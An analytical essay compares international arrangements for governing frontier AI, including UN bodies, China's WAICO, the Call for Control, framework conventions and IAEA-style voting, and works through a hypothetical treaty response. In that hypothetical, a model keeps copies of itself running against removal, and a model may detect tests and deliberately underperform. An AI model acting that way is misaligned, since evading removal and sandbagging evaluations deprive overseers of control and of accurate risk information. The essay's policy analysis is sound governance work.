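The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Under the 2025 resolution that created it, the panel must report every year on AI's opportunities and risks, but it may not cover military AI or prescribe policy. Because the panel reviews existing research, it will learn of a dangerous model only if someone has published something about it. It can still give blunt warnings, as it did in September 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, when it said that safeguards were "unravelling", as Anthony Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute,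 noted in *Statement*.

The panel presented its findings in Geneva in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and civil society. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session, shows that the heads of the ITU and UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy share its secretariat. allAfrica (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue lets those countries voice their views, but it can't adopt rules. It ends with a summary by its two co-chairs.

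### Safety institutes and the European convention

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*. The ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. They have run joint tests, partly to check whether evaluators in different countries get the same results from the same model. A global body would need this skill. But the institutes get access to unreleased models mostly through voluntary agreements with developers, and a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act.

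The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy legally requires countries that join to assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether any uses need a moratorium or a ban. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council. Countries report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their conduct but can't fine them. The convention also exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems, so it would rarely apply to a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

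### Reporting incidents across borders

High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A country without such a team may not know how to respond to a developer's warning, even a prompt one.

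A nuclear convention offers a good precedent for making warnings compulsory. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it requires a state to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It doesn't limit what anyone may build, which helps to explain why governments agreed so fast. An equivalent for AI would cover break-ins like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel between themselves, but other countries still depend on voluntary warnings.

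### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

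The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it isn't clear that WAICO legally exists yet.

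WAICO seems likely to do more to widen access to AI than to reduce its dangers. The Chinese spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and training for the global South, and Klerk lists exchanges of technology, joint research and help with national strategies. Neither mentions inspections or limits on training. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* reports that no Western country signed, and that the day after the signing China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

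Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa among the founders. All three also signed a largely Western appeal on frontier AI that September, so countries have not yet split into two closed blocs.

### Zeng's committee of all countries

In his 2023 essay, Zeng named a Global AI Safety Committee without describing its votes, staff or powers. Six weeks later, he told the UN Security Council that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He then joined a UN advisory body of 39 experts. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended the scientific panel and the dialogue, along with a fund, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office in the UN. It did not recommend an international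 AI agency, but said that states might need one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

The UN has therefore built the parts of this plan that involve research and discussion. A committee of all countries would add legitimacy, since every country could help write rules that affect it. But only a few of its 193 members would have a frontier developer to restrain, and the others couldn't make those few comply even if they outvoted them.

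### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led a more detailed appeal at the UN on 21 September 2026. Its first signatories were the president of the European Commission and 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press reports count 22 countries or "over 20", but the 22 names listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include the Commission's president and both Finland's president and its prime minister. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign. By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues.

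The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

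Those verbs leave much open. An institution could "enable" verification by publishing a manual or by sending inspectors. Convening states means calling a meeting, and the text does not indicate what the meeting could decide. The Straits Times described the Call as a demand for binding international oversight, which goes further than its text. Still, the Call is the only one of the recent government proposals that connects a model's test results to an international response.

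### Framework conventions and their protocols

Five days after Singapore signed the Call, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also wanted an institution that would do for AI some of what the ITU does for telecommunications and the IAEA for nuclear technology. He thinks that superpower rivalry and the money at stake make it too late for a halt, and that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful part. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

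A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. The treaty would commit countries to cooperate on AI's global benefits and risks, and they could then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. For example, a country could join a protocol on sharing incident reports without joining one that limits training.

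Leaving binding limits to later protocols makes it easier to start, but nobody can predict how long the protocols will take. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding targets, in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified it. If an AI convention signed in 2028 followed the climate timetable, its first protocol with binding limits would take effect in 2041. Negotiators could reduce the risk of such a delay by drafting the first protocol together with the convention.

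### An agency governed like the IAEA

The IAEA is usually proposed as a model because it has inspectors, but the way it makes decisions may be just as useful. Every member country has a seat in its General Conference, which meets once a year. A Board of Governors with 35 members makes most of the decisions. The outgoing Board gives 13 seats to the countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members. No member of the Board has a veto.

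An AI agency could copy this almost directly. The United States and China would be guaranteed seats, which they would probably insist on, and countries without frontier developers would still have a majority on the Board.

The agency would also be as slow as the IAEA. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. That delay was harmful but tolerable because Iran needed years to build centrifuges. AI develops faster, and less than four years passed between GPT-4 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

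### Guterres's deadline and the Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the end, they called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres wants countries to finish it within a year, with credible independent oversight in place.

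Despite the similar name, the proposed framework would be much weaker than Singapore's framework convention, which would be a treaty. Three days before the summit, Gill said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. In his opening speech, Guterres said he wanted compatible national approaches, not a single model for every country, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung.

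A text that needs no ratification could be ready by November 2027. It could also settle necessary details, such as what counts as a serious incident, before anyone drafts a treaty. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not care about the deadline.

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the United States planned to send a senior diplomat and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Both countries had already been willing to sign a text that required little of them. In February they were among 86 countries that endorsed a New Delhi summit declaration that contained no concrete commitments to regulate, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

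Much of the Bridgetown summit concerned countries that buy AI from abroad. Mottley agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wants to make this a condition of sale. The kill switch would protect Barbados from a faulty service it had bought, but not from an agent that broke in from somewhere else.

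### All states or the few with frontier models

A small group of countries would act faster and share secrets with fewer people. But countries outside it would bear the risk without a vote, and these might include the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose lithography machines and chips the group would need. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so a body open only to UN members would exclude one of the governments most useful to it.

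The IAEA's two tiers are one compromise. Another is to let any country join but delay the treaty from taking effect until the important countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications to take effect, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the gases it restricted. This reassured the early members that they wouldn't be restricting only themselves.

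The same rule would work less well for AI. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large clusters it had been able to count, and China about 15%. If a treaty took effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's computing power had ratified it, the United States could block it by staying out, but China could not. A better condition would name both countries, or require ratification by every state with a developer above a certain size. This would let either country stop the treaty from taking effect, but a halt that left out either one wouldn't achieve much.

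### Consensus or majority

Deciding by consensus protects a state from rules it never accepted, but it also lets the least willing state set the pace. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, began in 2014. Governments extended them to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Berliner Zeitung reports, citing the Associated Press.

A consensus requirement can also disable a body that already works. Appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court require consensus, which let the United States block them until, in December 2019, the court had too few judges to hear a case.

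Majority voting avoids this, but 79 countries recently approved a Russian text on AI over the objections of the United States. The United States is unlikely to give such a majority power over American companies. China might object just as strongly to a Western majority.

States could use different voting rules for different decisions. They could keep consensus for new duties and let a technical committee decide whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold. They could also choose what happens when neither side has enough votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection demanded by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state's allies therefore have to gather the votes, which under ordinary rules would be the accuser's task.

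### Seats for companies and civil society

Zeng didn't say whether the stakeholders outside government should have a vote. The International Labour Organization gives votes to employers and workers as well as governments. Each country sends four delegates to the organization's annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes independently.

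Developers have a better claim to take part than most industries, because they know things about their models that no government does. They also have a far greater interest in the result. Suppose a 40-seat committee decides on thresholds by a simple majority, and companies hold ten of the seats. They could block a strict threshold with the support of only ten of the 30 governments, because the remaining 20 votes would not be a majority. It would be safer to let companies give evidence and help write tests, but not vote on thresholds or on their own models.

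Civil society groups have less inside knowledge but can say in public what a diplomat can't. However, a few well-funded groups from rich countries could end up speaking for everybody else. Reserving places by region would help prevent this, as would paying for travel and translation, which costs very little compared with inspections.

### Paying for it

A body that relies on donations can lose a tenth of its income if it displeases one donor. Compulsory contributions are steadier as long as members pay, but the United States, which owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, has often paid late. An AI body with a budget of $200 million a year and the same scale of contributions would depend on the United States for $44 million.

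The industry could pay instead. A levy of 1% on a $140 million training run would raise $1.4 million, so the body would need about 143 such runs a year to cover its budget. But the levy would give the body a financial reason to keep training going, because a halt would remove its income when it had the most to check. An annual fee based on how many AI chips a company owns would avoid this, since companies would still own the chips during a halt.

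The budget for sharing benefits should be separate and much larger. Guterres has called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries would share. This spending is partly a matter of fairness and partly a way to secure agreement. A country that gives up the option of building frontier models will want something in return, and China's programme of training places suggests that others may offer it first.

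### What should trigger action

A body could act when a developer plans a training run above a certain amount of compute, when a model passes a capability threshold, when an incident occurs, or when a member asks it to. Compute gives the earliest warning but is only a rough guide to danger. Incidents give the best evidence, but waiting for them leaves the least time to respond.

Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has been met. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee met about the new coronavirus in China and split on whether it was an international emergency. The director-general declared one a week later, after the committee had changed its mind. The declaration didn't bind any government, and many did little for another month. An AI body would probably face a similar split, because a test result near a threshold is ambiguous and a false alarm could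 cost a company billions. One way round this is for the test result to automatically place a limited, temporary hold on the model while the committee deliberates.

### A model crosses a threshold

Suppose that states have adopted a framework convention and a protocol on frontier models with these rules:

1. If a test shows that a model has passed an agreed threshold, the developer must tell its own government and the body's secretariat within 72 hours.
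2. The model is then frozen. The developer may study it, but may not release it or use it to build other models.
3. Evaluators from three national safety institutes test it on the developer's premises. The host state picks one institute and the secretariat picks two.
4. Within 60 days, a council of 25 states votes on the freeze, which continues unless 17 members vote to end it.

One of the thresholds concerns loss of control. A model crosses it if, in at least 10% of trials on a closed network, it keeps copies of itself running for a week while a skilled team tries to remove them. An American company runs 20 trials on its newest model, which succeeds in four.

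#### Who is told

The company tells the US government and the secretariat. The secretariat then tells the council which threshold the model has crossed, but not how. Even that is sensitive, because every intelligence agency then learns which company's model is worth stealing. If copies of the model had also reached outside computers, the company would have to warn the owners of those computers directly.

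All this assumes that the company reports its results. A model with a true success rate of 20% will, by chance, succeed fewer than twice in 20 trials about 7% of the time. A company that ran all 20 trials ten times would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one result below the threshold, and could report only that one. The duty to report therefore has to cover every trial, and the evaluators need the complete records. The protocol would also have to make the tests compulsory.

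#### Who tests

The US government picks its own institute, and the secretariat picks those of Singapore and Japan. Picking China's would be harder, because the Americans would fear for the company's secrets. But if it were left out, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe the result, since all three institutes are friendly with Washington. A trusted cluster of the kind Shavit proposed would help, if engineers can build one.

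Suppose a company reports that its model has a dangerous capability, but the model succeeds in only one of the evaluators' 30 trials. The model may be less dangerous than the company thought, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The protocol should specify in advance whether the company's result or the evaluators' result counts. Using the worse one is the cautious choice, although it makes companies regret having reported a bad result.

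#### Who decides

The default outcome when the council can't reach the required vote matters more here than the exact size of the majority. If 12 of the 25 members want to end the freeze and 13 want to keep it, the freeze continues, because ending it takes 17 votes. If the protocol instead required 17 votes to continue the freeze, the same split would release the model. If continuing it required consensus, the American member alone could release the model by objecting.

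An indefinite freeze could be too strict, since nine hostile states could keep a harmless model off the market forever. The protocol could let the company apply again every 60 days with new evidence.

#### If the host state refuses

The president announces that the model is vital to national security, sends the foreign evaluators home and tells the company to carry on. The council can publish what it knows and then ask members to exclude the company from their markets, an idea that already has some support. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before getting access to markets, and 18 heads of state or government had signed that text by then, according to allAfrica.

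Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year, 40% of it in countries that follow the council. If those countries excluded all of its products, it would lose $20 billion a year. If they excluded only the frozen model, it might lose nothing, because it may have planned to keep that model for its own research. A company that expected the model to give it a permanent lead might accept even the $20 billion loss.

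Members could go further and stop supplying the United States with chips or chipmaking equipment. But many of them rely on it for their defence, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing that protection. The United States would veto any sanctions in the Security Council. China would meanwhile have little reason to keep its own models frozen.

The design would probably be effective against a developer in a smaller country that imports its chips, which is also why smaller countries might call it unfair. Against the United States or China, it would mainly warn other governments that a model good at spreading between computers existed, so they could start repairing their most important systems. That warning would be useful, but it wouldn't help much if the model escaped the following week.

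#### The same case under other arrangements

| Arrangement | Who learns of the result | Who tests the model | What follows if the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force in December 2026 | Perhaps California, in a confidential summary, and the EU if the company plans to sell the model there | The company and anyone it invites | The EU can keep the model off its own market |
| Zeng's committee | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
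| The Call for Control | The states that the institution convenes | Independent evaluators | They meet, and the text goes no further |
| Guterres's framework | Other countries, if the incident-sharing rules cover test results | Independent evaluators, under national rules | Each country applies its own laws |
| A framework convention with no protocol | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | Members can start to negotiate a protocol |
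| An agency like the IAEA | The agency's board | The agency's inspectors | The board reports to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto |
| WAICO | Nobody, as far as its published aims show | Nobody, as far as its published aims show | Nothing, because the United States hasn't joined |

Aguirre wants every country to act without waiting for any of these, by requiring a licence before companies develop or release such systems, holding executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shutting out companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. In this case a licensing law in Germany or Kenya would do about as much as the council's market ban. An American law would do far more, because the company would have needed its own government's permission to train the model, and American courts and police could enforce a refusal. An international body would then have the easier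 job of assuring China that the Americans were applying their own law.
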